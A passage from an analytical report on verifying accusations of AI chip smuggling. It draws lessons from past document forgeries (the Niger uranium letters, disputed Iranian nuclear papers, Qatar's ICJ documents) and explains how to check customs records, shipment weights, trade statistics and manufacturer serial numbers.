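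VOA reported that the IAEA also compared the papers' format, contents and signatures with correspondence from Niger's government. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the papers were not authentic. Four days later, the week before the invasion of Iraq began, the CIA accepted the finding in *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003).

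Some of the simplest checks were done late or not at all. The CIA had noticed the wrong weekday in March 2002, a year before ElBaradei spoke. When Walsh visited Niger's capital after the invasion, the president's secretary and the former ambassador to Rome both said their government had never seen the letters, so Walsh gave them copies from an internet café. A government accused of signing a contract may lie, but it can also produce a real signature, a register of outgoing letters and the name of the minister at the time.

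The claim could also be checked without the letters. Cirincione (2004) pointed out in *Niger Uranium* that 500 tonnes was about a sixth of Niger's yearly production, and that a French-led consortium controlled both mines and sold the output before it was mined. The State Department's analysts calculated that the shipment would need 25 large lorries to drive at least 1,000 miles to the sea. Iraq already had about 500 tonnes of yellowcake under IAEA seal, and no plant to process it. The State Department's intelligence bureau had called the first report "highly suspect" in 2001 on grounds like these. Its argument was good but not decisive, since corrupt officials might have arranged a sale without the consortium's knowledge. In February 2002 the US embassy in Niger advised against dismissing the idea.

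An inspection of the supposed uranium settled less than it should have. In November 2002 the US Navy reported that uranium for Iraq was in a warehouse in Cotonou, the port in Benin through which Niger exports its yellowcake. An officer from the defence attaché's office went there on 17 December and saw bales of cotton. The officer had no radiation detector and could not tell whether the bales hid anything. The attaché's office, busy with crises in two neighbouring countries, did not publish the result until February. Nobody telephoned the businessman who had offered information about the deal, although the Navy report included his number. As late as June 2003, the Defense Intelligence Agency was still citing that report as a sign of Iraqi interest.

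### Why earlier readers let the letters through

In an interview for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series by the US national laboratory PNNL, Baute said his team's advantage was a "coherent picture" of Iraq. Inspectors had spent years visiting its sites and knew the state of its nuclear work up to 1998. When a defector told a story, they could recognise information that had been true 15 years earlier and pick out anything new. He said a new claim that flatly contradicted this picture deserved more investigation, through open sources, further questions and, in Iraq's case, a visit.

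Baute also wanted analysts to consider at least two possibilities for every item: that it was good, and that it had a flaw they should try to find. The flaw could come from a contaminated sample, a reader without the right technical background or disinformation from a third party.

A coherent view of a state's activities can also mislead. In 2002 most US agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and some analysts treated evidence to the contrary as Iraqi deception. Baute's view was better because it was based on inspections and because he investigated further when evidence contradicted it. Anyone judging an accusation about AI chips would need a similar basis, such as a record of the accused state's known data centres and suppliers compiled before the accusation was made.

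Baute was most troubled that the letters had passed through many hands in national governments before reaching him. He blamed "stove pipe", a term that usually refers to information that stays inside one channel, but which he used to mean that people shape their analysis to please the level above. He thought officials took the letters at face value because they needed proof of an Iraqi nuclear revival. One CIA analyst's account supports him. The analyst said he would not have included uranium in the best case against Iraq, but lowered his threshold when asked what evidence there was besides some aluminium tubes.

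Stovepiping in the ordinary sense explains at least as much. In October 2002, CIA analysts thought they already had the verbatim text, so they did not ask for the papers and had no stamp, signature or letterhead to examine until mid-January 2003. They then sent the papers for translation, and the Office of the Vice President paper notes that the translation lost the errors of format and grammar. In *Niger Conclusions* (2004), the Senate intelligence committee criticised the CIA for failing to obtain copies sooner and to examine them carefully afterwards. Baute's account also leaves out the State Department analyst, who had seen the problem in October and told colleagues in January that the agreement was probably a hoax.

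Iraq remained under suspicion after the letters were exposed as forgeries. In its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), the IAEA called the specific allegations unfounded but warned against inferring that Iraq had never tried to import uranium. Britain stood by its claim, citing separate intelligence, and an official British inquiry later called the claim well founded. Cirincione thought the separate evidence shaky. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

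In June 2003 the FBI thought that whoever forged the documents had acted alone and for profit, and it later rejected the theory that the forgery was part of a campaign to influence US policy. IRmep objects that the bureau's leadership never let investigators pursue the American officials who had used the material. If the FBI was right, a forged dossier about AI chips could also come from someone who has no stake in the dispute and only wants to sell it.

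### The annotated letter to Kimia Maadan

The IAEA received a larger collection of papers about Iran and reached a different view. The United States and other governments gave it documents that purported to show secret Iranian work on nuclear weapons between 2001 and 2003. Iran called them forgeries. The investigative journalist Gareth Porter argued for Iran's position in *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009).

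Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, objected that none of the supposedly top-secret papers had a security marking and that letters from the defence ministry had no government seals. A senior IAEA official conceded to Porter that the markings were missing but said this was "not a killer argument", because the governments that supplied the papers might have removed them. Porter replied that an intelligence service was unlikely to remove marks that help to prove authenticity. However, a service might remove a marking that could reveal whose copy had leaked. The official's answers suggested that the agency had not asked the suppliers whether they had removed any markings.

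The most instructive item is a letter of May 2003 from an engineering firm to Kimia Maadan, a private Iranian company that other papers in the collection linked to a secret project to process uranium. Only handwritten notes on the copy that an unnamed government gave the IAEA connected the letter to that project. The notes mentioned people whom other papers in the collection identified as participants.

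In January 2008 Iran showed inspectors the original, which had no handwriting on it. According to Soltanieh, the inspectors accepted it as authentic. Iran concluded that an outsider had obtained a harmless business letter and added the handwritten notes. The IAEA instead concluded that the original tied the collection to Iran. The senior official suggested to Porter that Iranians had whited out the notes, or that there were two originals and the sender had kept the annotated one.

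The original shows that whoever supplied the copy had access to real Iranian correspondence, but a spy who photographed an annotated letter and a forger who annotated a stolen one would both have had that access. Porter suggested asking the engineering firm whether it had kept a second original, and the official gave no sign that the agency had asked. An examiner could also have studied the ink on the annotated sheet, but the IAEA had only a copy.

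An allegation about AI chips could take the same form. A forger could add a note, such as the name of a military laboratory, to the margin of a genuine invoice, and the invoice itself would still pass every check. The seller's copy would at least show whether the note was there when the invoice went out.

The IAEA had broader reasons for taking the Iranian collection seriously. Porter quotes the agency as believing that the material came from several sources at different times, was detailed and was generally consistent. The Niger case is a reason for caution on each point. Its "verbatim text" was also detailed, and reports that seemed to come from different places agreed because they had a common origin. Governments rarely let an international agency find out whether their sources are independent.

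Claims of corroboration were also exaggerated as they were repeated. The senior official told Porter that, according to a *Washington Post* report, three laboratories had tested the documents and two had found them credible. The reporter, Dafna Linzer, said she had not written that. Her article described simulations at one laboratory, Sandia, which suggested that the missile designs were meant to carry a nuclear weapon but that none would have worked. These flaws are weak evidence of forgery, since real engineers also produce designs that fail.

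Porter returned to the subject in IPS's *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014), which concerns a document on high-explosive experiments. The IAEA connected the document to Vyacheslav Danilenko, a Ukrainian specialist in making tiny diamonds with explosives, who had lectured in Iran. He had co-written a paper, available online, on using fibre-optic cables to monitor shock waves, and the disputed document described such cables. Porter argues that a forger could have taken the technique from the published paper. That is possible, but a real programme that had Danilenko's help would have used the technique too, so the match does little to show whether the document is genuine.

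ElBaradei, who had exposed the Niger letters, also doubted some of the Iranian material. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, told IPS that ElBaradei distrusted a two-page document from Israel because it had no chain of custody (a record of everyone who has held an item since its discovery), no identifiable source and no official markings.

In December 2015, under ElBaradei's successor, the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, but that the work did not go beyond feasibility and scientific studies. This finding makes it unlikely that the whole collection was invented, but it does not authenticate the handwriting on the letter to Kimia Maadan.

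### Altered dates in the Gchine records

Kimia Maadan also appears in a case where Iran is the suspected forger. The company built a uranium mill at Gchine, in southern Iran. Iran told the IAEA that the mill had always been civilian, that its Atomic Energy Organization had hired Kimia Maadan to build it, and that the company had ceased to exist on 8 June 2003. Iran supplied a document to support that date.

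In 2018 Israel seized a large archive of nuclear papers in Tehran. One of them was a typed and stamped notice that the authorities had dissolved a company called Kimia Maadan Natanz. Albright and Burkhard (2020) examined the notice in *Gchine Coverup*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. The notice gave the date of dissolution as 7 February 2002, but above the typed date someone had written 8 June 2003 in blue ink, the date that Iran gave the IAEA. Albright and Burkhard think the handwriting was an instruction to prepare a false version. They think Iran needed the company to appear to have survived until 2003 so that its work would fit a civilian contract rather than a military project.

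They checked the two dates against Iran's official gazette. The notice was announcement number 32/40479. In the gazette's online database, they found number 32/40478, for an unrelated company, on the typed date. Announcements from 8 June 2003 had far lower numbers, including 32/9117 and 32/9148, apparently because the sequence restarts with each Iranian year in March. Whoever altered the dates had changed the month and year but not the number.

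Checking the neighbouring numbers is a good test because they belonged to companies with no part in the dispute. Invoices, air waybills and customs declarations often have running numbers too, so a checker can ask for the documents numbered just before and after the one in question.

The test favours the typed date over the handwritten one, but it cannot prove the notice is genuine, since a careful forger could have looked up a suitable number in the same database. Albright and Burkhard had not seen the version that Iran gave the IAEA, and they describe Kimia Maadan Natanz as "likely" the company in Iran's account. They also searched the database for the notice under its supposed 2003 date and found nothing, although the search function was unreliable.

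Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the annotated letter. If the authorities dissolved Kimia Maadan in February 2002, an engineering firm wrote to it 15 months after that. Iran produced the original of the letter, and inspectors reportedly accepted it. The company may have kept working after its deregistration, or two related firms may have shared a name. The engineering firm's files could help explain this discrepancy too.

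### Genuine orders for a disputed purpose

Another Iranian dispute was over the purpose of genuine orders. In the early 1990s, the Physics Research Centre, a body with military links, ordered equipment from foreign suppliers by telex, often in the name of a university in Tehran. The orders included vacuum equipment, magnets and a balancing machine, all of which can be used for teaching or for enriching uranium. Iran did not deny the purchases but said the equipment was for the university. In 2008 the IAEA found Iran's answers "not inconsistent" with that use. In 2012, after obtaining about 1,600 of the telexes, the Institute for Science and International Security argued that the overall pattern pointed to a secret military programme.

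To settle the argument, investigators needed to find the machines and learn who had used them. More evidence that the telexes were authentic would not have been enough. AI chips create the same difficulty, because a university that orders 500 of them may want them for its own researchers or for the army.

### Qatar's 82 documents

In the 1990s Qatar and Bahrain took a dispute over the Hawar Islands and other territory to the International Court of Justice. Qatar built much of its written case on 82 historical documents that supported its claim to the islands. Many were supposedly letters between rulers and officials of the region. In 1997 Bahrain told the court that the 82 documents were forgeries.

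Experts examined the documents' seals and other physical features, and compared their contents with the known history of the period. Qatar commissioned its own experts and reported in 1998 that they disagreed about whether the documents were materially authentic. It said its experts had also found exaggerations in Bahrain's criticism of the historical content. Qatar nevertheless announced that it would disregard all 82 documents so that the court could turn to the merits of the case.

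The court recorded that decision in an order of February 1999 and never ruled on whether the documents were forged or who had made them. In 2001 it awarded the Hawar Islands to Bahrain, relying mainly on a British decision of 1939. Yves Fortier, the judge Bahrain had appointed, wrote in a separate opinion that the court should have said more about the documents because they had damaged Qatar's case.

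Withdrawal was a practical solution for the court, which could decide who owned the islands without the documents. An accusation about AI chips, however, might rest entirely on forged records. If the accuser withdrew them and the tribunal made no finding, the accused state would have no ruling that cleared it, and the forger would be free to try again.

### A false report about Ukraine's weapons

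Some forgers fake news reports instead of procurement papers. In October 2023 a video made to look like a BBC News report spread on social media. It claimed that Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using public information, had found that Ukraine sold Western-supplied weapons to Hamas. Bellingcat denied finding this and called the video a fabrication. A BBC journalist confirmed that the report was fake.

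The forger offered no checkable invoice, serial number or shipping record, and relied only on the reputations of two organisations. The video was easy to disprove because both organisations could disown it. BIS could likewise disown a forged chip report issued in its name, but an anonymous "intelligence assessment" would have no named author to do so.

### What exposed the forgeries

Errors in their content exposed the Niger letters as forgeries, and a reader could find those errors with a calendar, a list of ministers and a search engine. Future forgers are less likely to make such mistakes, since they can use an AI model to check names, dates and laws. They would find it harder to reproduce a signature or filing system they had never seen, so comparing suspect papers with genuine ones, as the IAEA did with correspondence from Niger, is the better method for checkers.

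Original documents did not settle any of these cases. Iran's copy of the letter, which lacked the handwritten notes, raised a fair doubt about them but could not show who had added them. In Qatar's case, experts examined the documents and still disagreed. Information held by third parties was more useful, such as the gazette numbers of unrelated Iranian companies and the BBC's knowledge of what it had broadcast.

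How long a forgery lasted depended less on its quality than on how soon it reached someone with a record that could disprove it. The Ukraine video lasted about a day. The Niger story circulated in Washington for nearly 17 months, although Baute needed only hours to discredit the letters once he had them. Iran's date for the end of Kimia Maadan remained in IAEA reporting for 12 years, until researchers compared it with a numbering system that Iran had published.

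## Checking a trail against customs and shipping data

Customs data, like the Iranian gazette, are dated, numbered records kept by an agency that usually has no part in the dispute. But the exporter writes the customs entry, and customs usually files it without opening the boxes.

### From declaration to database

An export declaration gives the value, destination, quantity, weight and tariff code of the goods. The tariff code is a number from an international list that customs services use to set duties and compile statistics. Customs software rejects incomplete forms and flags some consignments as risky. Officers open only a small share of the crates, so most entries in the database are what the declarant typed and have not been checked against the goods.

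A search of customs records for AI servers can miss shipments that were declared as something else. On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspected the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, where goods can wait without formally entering Malaysia, and found 72 AI servers described as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October they found 30 more at the airport, described as electric components, as Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports. Both consignments were bound for another Asian country without the permit that Malaysia has required since 2025. If officers had not opened these crates, both false descriptions would have stayed on file.

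Commercial vendors such as Panjiva and ImportGenius collect shipment records from many countries, translate the descriptions, merge different spellings of company names and sell access to the result. A vendor may mistakenly combine the records of two unrelated firms or lose a model number in translation, so a checker should ask for the original customs declaration behind the vendor's copy.

What outsiders can obtain varies by country.

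| Place | What outsiders can normally get | Main gap for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ship manifests, shipment by shipment | No aircraft manifests, export declarations or prices, and companies can ask customs to withhold their names |
| Peru and some other Latin American countries | Individual declarations | Little of the AI-chip trade passes through them |
| India | Shipment records from vendors | Since 2022 it has been an offence to publish such records with traders' names |
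| Vietnam | Official totals, and shipment records from vendors | Vendors seldom explain how they got the records |
| China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore | Official totals by tariff code and partner country | No company names in the official figures |

The lack of American aircraft manifests matters most, because servers that cost $250,000 each usually travel by air. Only government investigators, such as the agents in New Jersey, can search American export declarations.

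### Following one shipment

The search starts in the exporting country, where someone had to file a declaration if the goods left lawfully. Searching for "H100" finds only declarations that name the chip, so a checker should also search by company, date, weight and tariff code. If an accuser supplies a spreadsheet that supposedly came from a vendor, the checker should look up the same entry independently, preferably with the customs service, because anyone can edit a spreadsheet.

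The next step is to find the matching import declaration. It is stronger evidence if a different person filed it, but a forwarder with offices in both countries may have prepared both declarations from one invoice. The two declarations may also differ. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), a paper about goods that reach the United States through third countries, lists re-invoicing, relabelling and new export documents among the services that logistics hubs provide. An honest distributor in Singapore also issues a new invoice, with its own name and a higher price, whenever it resells a server. A change of seller or value between two legs of a journey is therefore a reason to ask for the resale contract, but weak evidence of wrongdoing.

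An air waybill number begins with a code for the airline and ends with a check digit, which anyone can calculate from the digits before it. Shipping container numbers have a check digit too. A wrong digit points to a typing error or an invented number. Since a correct one proves very little, it is better to ask the airline whether it issued the waybill. Flight-tracking websites, which record signals from aircraft, and similar services for ships can confirm that a flight or voyage took place on the stated date and stopped at the places listed in the papers, but they can't confirm what was aboard.

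The Hao Global case shows why it is worth asking the carrier for its records. According to The Wire China, which drew on court documents, the company bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, from Lenovo in October 2024. Hao Global's owner told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States. The following month, a logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina and took them to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. An investigator who saw an American end user in Lenovo's file could have found the two foreign airports in the logistics company's file.

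Finally, the checker compares quantity, value and weight. Quantities cause many false alarms because one form may correctly list a shipment as 64 servers, another as 512 chips and a third as a few dozen pallets. An analyst who reads a server count as a chip count will be off by a factor of eight.

### The arithmetic of 232 servers

The Thailand orders provide real numbers for these comparisons. CRN reports that the indictment reproduces a purchase order dated 29 December 2023 for 232 Supermicro SYS-821GE-TNHR servers. The total was $61,788,560.

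> $61,788,560 ÷ 232 = $266,330

The total divides evenly, which suggests that whoever wrote the order multiplied a unit price by a quantity. A forger would probably do the same, so this rules out only a carelessly invented total.

It is harder to tell whether $266,330 was a normal price. H100s were scarce in late 2023, so the best comparison would be another customer's quotation from the same month. The public prices for this model are undated and probably later. AVADirect lists it at retail for $271,809 (*Supermicro SuperServer SYS-821GE-TNHR-1*), about 2% above the order's price, and for $338,129 (*Supermicro SuperServer SYS-821GE-TNHR-2*), 27% above it. Memory, drives and network cards can account for a difference that large. Hao Global's boards cost $180,000 each, which would leave about $86,000 of the order's unit price for the rest of the server and the seller's margin. None of these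 figures makes the order look odd, but they could not reveal a price that was wrong by 20%.

The full order was 750 servers for about $170 million, an average of only about $227,000 each, but 150 of them contained no restricted chips. If the other 600 cost $266,330 each, they would account for $159.8 million, leaving about $68,000 for each of the 150. That is a believable price for a server with lesser chips, so the two totals are compatible.

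Weight is a better test because the carrier has its own reasons to measure it. Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer SYS-821GE-TNHR* (2026) gives the server's packed weight as 102.1 kg. NVIDIA (2024) gives 170.45 kg for its DGX H100, which has the same height and number of chips.

| Published weight | One server | 232 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, unpacked | 75.3 kg | 17.5 tonnes |
| Supermicro, packed | 102.1 kg | 23.7 tonnes |
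| NVIDIA DGX H100, unpacked | 130.45 kg | 30.3 tonnes |
| NVIDIA DGX H100, packed | 170.45 kg | 39.5 tonnes |

The makers may have weighed different configurations. NVIDIA describes its unpacked figure as a maximum, and Supermicro's datasheet does not list the parts included in the weighed server. A waybill for 25 tonnes would fit the order, and one for 38 tonnes might, but one for 3 tonnes would fit only if the servers travelled in several batches. For the 64 servers on the invented Johor invoice, the two packed weights give a range of 6.5 to 10.9 tonnes. A checker who needs a narrower range can ask the manufacturer for the shipping weight of the exact configuration.

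An authentic waybill can show both a gross weight and a higher chargeable weight, because airlines charge for bulky cargo by volume, usually counting 6,000 cubic centimetres as one kilogram. Supermicro's package measures 698 by 750 by 1,300 millimetres, so 232 of them take up about 158 cubic metres and are charged as 26.3 tonnes, although they weigh 23.7 tonnes by Supermicro's figure. An analyst who compares the gross weight on one document with the chargeable weight on another will find a discrepancy of more than two tonnes that is not a sign of forgery.

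The order passes all these tests, but according to CRN the sale fell through and the seller refunded the part payment. A plausible price and weight show only that the author of a document knew the product. To find out whether anything shipped, a checker has to look for a carrier that accepted about 24 tonnes of cargo, and there should be none here because the sale fell through.

### Why two countries' totals disagree

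Without shipment-level records, a checker can still use mirror statistics, which compare one country's recorded exports with its trading partner's recorded imports. Juniewicz did this for the research group Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

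Smuggling would explain the direction of that $3.2 billion gap. An exporter in Malaysia may want to hide AI servers from local or American officials, while the buyer in China has less reason to hide them from Chinese customs. The gap is also too large to dismiss as noise. But honest declarations can also disagree, so a checker has to estimate by how much.

Re-exports are the most serious complication. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which resells them to a company in Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, but China may record an import from Malaysia, because importing countries generally classify goods by where they were made rather than where the last seller was. The mirror statistics then show Chinese imports from Malaysia with no matching Malaysian exports to China, even though nobody has falsified a record. A checker could estimate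 the size of this effect by comparing Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong with Hong Kong's re-exports of Malaysian goods to China.

Timing matters less. Goods that leave in late December and arrive in January are recorded in different years, but they should have little effect on a two-year total. Valuation matters somewhat more, since import values normally include freight and insurance and export values do not. But on goods worth well over $1,000 a kilogram, these would add only a small percentage, too little to explain why China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's.

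A shipment can be missing from a country's trade statistics even when every document is truthful, because import and export totals usually exclude goods that only pass through. The papers for the 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur listed Malaysia as a transit point, so the shipment might never have appeared in Malaysia's trade figures even with an accurate description.

Company accounts can't replace trade data because they may record revenue by where customers are billed rather than where goods are shipped. Fortune reported that customers who gave Singapore as their billing location accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for only 1–2%. Someone who compared Nvidia's accounts with Singapore's imports would conclude that billions of dollars' worth of chips had vanished from Singapore, when most had never gone there.

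Even if smuggling caused the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures, the gap could not confirm a particular trail. The $17.9 million on the Johor invoice is about half of one per cent of the gap, which would look much the same whether or not that sale happened. An accuser who cites the gap shows only that diversion through Malaysia is plausible, which a forger could also have learned from the news.

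### One heading for laptops and AI servers

Tariff codes are too broad to identify AI chips. Heading 8471 covers nearly every kind of computer, from laptops to servers with eight H100s, and heading 8473 covers their parts. According to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), Nvidia classifies its AI servers under the narrower code 8471.50 and its separate accelerators under 8473.30, but Taiwan's trade agency published figures only by heading. Even figures for the narrower codes would not have isolated AI servers, because 8471.50 also covers ordinary servers.

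News reports on the surge in Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia in early 2025 show how confusing this can be. They gave several figures for March alone, and some described the goods as computer systems while others described them as GPUs (graphics processing units, which include Nvidia's accelerators).

| Report | March 2025 | Goods, as described |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* | $1.87 billion | Computer systems |
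| Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) | $1.96 billion | GPUs |
| The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* | Almost $2 billion | GPUs |
| TrendForce | $2.40 billion | Computer systems |

The first and last rows cite the same agency for the same type of goods in the same month, yet they differ by more than half a billion dollars. Their March 2024 baselines also differ, at $402 million and $161 million, so one implies growth of 366% and the other almost 1,390%. The agency may have revised its data, or the reports may have used different codes. The second report took its numbers from a post on X. A checker should consult the agency's own tables and note the exact code before quoting any of these figures.

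All four agree that exports rose steeply, and the rise was probably real. According to the X post, they reached $2.74 billion in April and $6.45 billion over the first four months, more than in all of 2024. These totals don't show what the buyers did with the machines, and they fit any mixture of several explanations. Malaysia was building data centres, and a US rule due to take effect that May gave buyers a reason to stock up. A lawyer told The Economist that Chinese companies could obtain restricted chips fairly easily by setting up local subsidiaries. Smugglers may also have taken a share.

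Weight can partly make up for the broad customs codes. The 232 servers would be worth between $1,560 and $2,610 per kilogram, depending on which packed weight is correct, while an $800 laptop that weighs 2.5 kg in its box is worth $320 per kilogram. If customs publishes both weight and value, a sharp rise in value per kilogram suggests that expensive servers have replaced laptops. This check cannot distinguish servers that need a licence from those that do not, and it depends on declared values.

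### C4ADS's fifty shipments

In September 2026, C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, published a study of individual shipments instead of totals (C4ADS, 2026). It combined Southeast Asian trade data with company records to look for restricted Nvidia chips that had gone on to Hong Kong or China. It found 50 export shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. The study also covers Chinese university purchases and the ownership of Megaspeed, a large importer of Nvidia hardware.

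The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one eight-chip server. If all the goods had been H100s at the price Hao Global paid, $13.4 million would have bought about 600 chips. That is enough to matter to one laboratory but much smaller than the quantities in the American indictments.

C4ADS counted only chips that the available records named explicitly, and it says its findings "almost certainly understate" the amount diverted. That is reasonable, since such a count would have missed both Malaysian seizures. One likely reason some declarants named restricted chips is that they had little to fear from local customs. Malaysia did not require a permit for these chips until 2025, so for much of the period an exporter there could have described them truthfully without breaking a Malaysian rule. If that is right, the permit requirement may have made the data less useful by giving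 smugglers a new reason to declare the chips as "computer components".

The $13.4 million is about 0.4 per cent of the $3.2 billion gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures. The two studies cover different routes and years, so their totals should not be expected to match. Still, a difference that large means either that most smuggled servers crossed borders under other descriptions or that much of the gap has an innocent cause. Investigators cannot tell which from customs data alone.

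All Eyes on Wagner, a group of open-source investigators, had earlier found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identified six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 and destined for two Chinese companies. In two of them, a Vietnamese company sent a Hong Kong firm 8 A100s in July 2024 and 16 in October. C4ADS may have counted some of the same shipments, and both groups relied on what declarants had written, so neither finding independently confirms the other.

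In separate work for the New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers containing restricted chips from Taiwan and also sent similar hardware abroad. Trade data can usually show only that the hardware is similar, because without serial numbers nobody can tell whether an import record and an export record refer to the same machines.

Each of the 50 shipments would need further checks before anyone used it against a government. Some may have been returns for repair, or broken boards that a declarant described by their original model. The American authorities may have licensed a few. The name of an importer in Hong Kong does not identify the final user. A checker would need the entries themselves to investigate any of this. For its research on university contracts, C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* cites the organisation's own data, which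 is available on request. An investigator should request data offered in this way, then look for the same entries in other sources.

### False entries and missing ones

Suppose a checker searches for the Johor invoice and finds a Singapore export declaration in the official database. It has a valid number, the right date and companies, and lists 64 servers. This proves that someone filed a declaration but, like an authentic bill of lading, it does not prove what the crates held.

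Someone who filed a false customs declaration to incriminate a company would be taking a risk, because customs authorities record who submits each declaration and filing a false one is an offence. The checker should therefore find out who filed it, who paid for the freight and what weight the carrier recorded. The importing country's records also help, because someone there has to clear the goods and usually pay tax on them, even if the named recipient knows nothing about the shipment.

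A forged invoice can also match a real shipment. Vendors sell their data to almost anyone, so a forger could write an invoice that matches a genuine entry, much as the text of the Niger agreement matched reports of a real ambassador's trip. In that case, the matching date, companies and value show only that the forger had seen the database. Details that vendors do not sell, such as the serial numbers on the seller's packing list or the forwarder's own house bill, are better evidence.

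If the search finds no matching shipment, the sale may never have happened, a smuggler may have described the servers as something else, the goods may have passed through in transit, or the data vendor may lack that week's records. A missing record is weak evidence until the checker knows how complete the database is.

A checker can test whether the database would be likely to include the Johor shipment by looking up shipments known to have taken place, ideally by the same exporter or airline in the same month. If the database contains 19 out of 20 of them, the absence of the Johor shipment is informative, but if it contains only 4, the absence is almost no evidence that the shipment didn't happen.

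That test does not help with false descriptions, because the missing servers could be listed in the database as adapters. A checker can instead search for any cargo between the two places that weighed 6.5 to 10.9 tonnes, whatever its description. Singapore's customs service could run that search far better than an outsider, and could include every other consignment to the same address. If no cargo of that weight moved under any description, fabrication becomes the more likely explanation. A smuggler could still avoid detection by sending the servers a few at a time, and the shipments C4ADS found were worth, on average, about as much as a single server.

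## Manufacturers' records, and the Megaspeed count that did not match

Manufacturers keep records of serial numbers, which customs entries usually lack. If an alleged invoice lists any, a checker can ask the manufacturer whether it built the machines and who first bought them. The answer is good evidence about the first sale but much weaker about anything later.

### What the chip maker and the server maker know

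Nvidia designs AI chips and pays other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Nvidia's records should show how many chips it received, how many passed testing and how it allocated them among customers. Each finished module has a serial number, which Nvidia can match to a model, a build date and a first buyer.

That buyer is usually a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell, which knows which modules went into which machine. An eight-chip server has at least ten identifying numbers: one for each module, one for the baseboard that connects them and one for the server itself. The server maker also has its customer's name and delivery address.

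Repair requests can show where a chip went after it was sold. An owner who reports a faulty chip normally has to give its serial number and an address for the replacement, and faults are common. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips caused 148 interruptions in 54 days and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. At that rate, 50,000 running chips would have about 4,500 such faults a year. Many would need only a restart, but it would be odd if an operator of 50,000 chips never asked for a replacement. An owner of smuggled chips, however, has a strong reason to avoid contacting the manufacturer.

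Nvidia knows less about its chips after each resale. *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (Tom's Hardware) reports that individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside complete servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that diversion probably came from leakage at the company's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

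Nvidia still knows more than the phrase might suggest. Tim Teter, its general counsel, had testified the day before that Nvidia can see who its server makers' customers are, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). So Nvidia can often identify the first two buyers, but to learn about the third, it depends on what the others tell it or on sending someone to look. Late in 2024 it reportedly asked Supermicro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia, according to TrendForce. Such an audit works only if the auditors see the real machines, and prosecutors allege that Supermicro's auditors saw dummy servers.

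### Checking a serial number from an invoice

Suppose the accuser in the Johor example also produces a packing list with 64 server serial numbers. The checker asks the server maker which of the numbers it issued, when it built each machine and where it shipped each one. The checker should not name the supposed buyer, and should mix in some control numbers, including a few invented ones. If the maker confirms the invented numbers too, it has not looked the numbers up properly.

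The checker then gives Nvidia the module numbers from the server maker's build records and asks when it shipped them. A server that left Singapore on 3 March cannot contain a module that Nvidia finished in April.

| Maker's answer | What it suggests | What it leaves open | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never issued the number | Someone invented or miscopied it | Whether that was a smuggler, an accuser or a careless typist | Rule out slips such as O for 0, then ask for a photograph of the label |
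| It sold the machine to a different buyer | Someone copied the number, or that buyer resold the machine | Which of these happened | Ask the recorded buyer for the machine or the resale papers |
| The recorded buyer still has the machine | The list is wrong about that machine | Whether the rest of the list is wrong | Switch the machine on and read the numbers from its chips |
| It sold the machine to a distributor and knows nothing more | Very little | Every explanation | Ask the distributor and its freight forwarder |
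| It sold the machine to the seller named on the invoice | The author of the list had access to real records | Where the machine went next | Look for delivery records and repair claims |

In this example, the maker might reply that it sold 24 of the 64 servers to Ardent Rack Systems, the seller on the invoice, and 36 to a data centre in Ohio, and that it never issued the other four numbers. If the Ohio data centre can show that it has its 36 machines, the list supports a sale of at most 24 servers, or 192 chips. A state 200 H100-equivalents below its cap would exceed it with 512 more chips but not with 192, so someone may have added servers to the record of a real sale to make a lawful total look like a breach.

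An unissued number does not clear the accused state, because smugglers invent them too, as they allegedly did in the New Jersey warehouse.

For the same reason, an inspector should not rely on stickers. Nvidia's management software can read a serial number stored in the hardware. Since the H100, Nvidia's data-centre chips have also contained a secret key, which a chip can use to prove its identity by signing a random message. A dummy server could not do this, but the inspector would need to be sure that the reply came from the machine in the room and not from a chip elsewhere.

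### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

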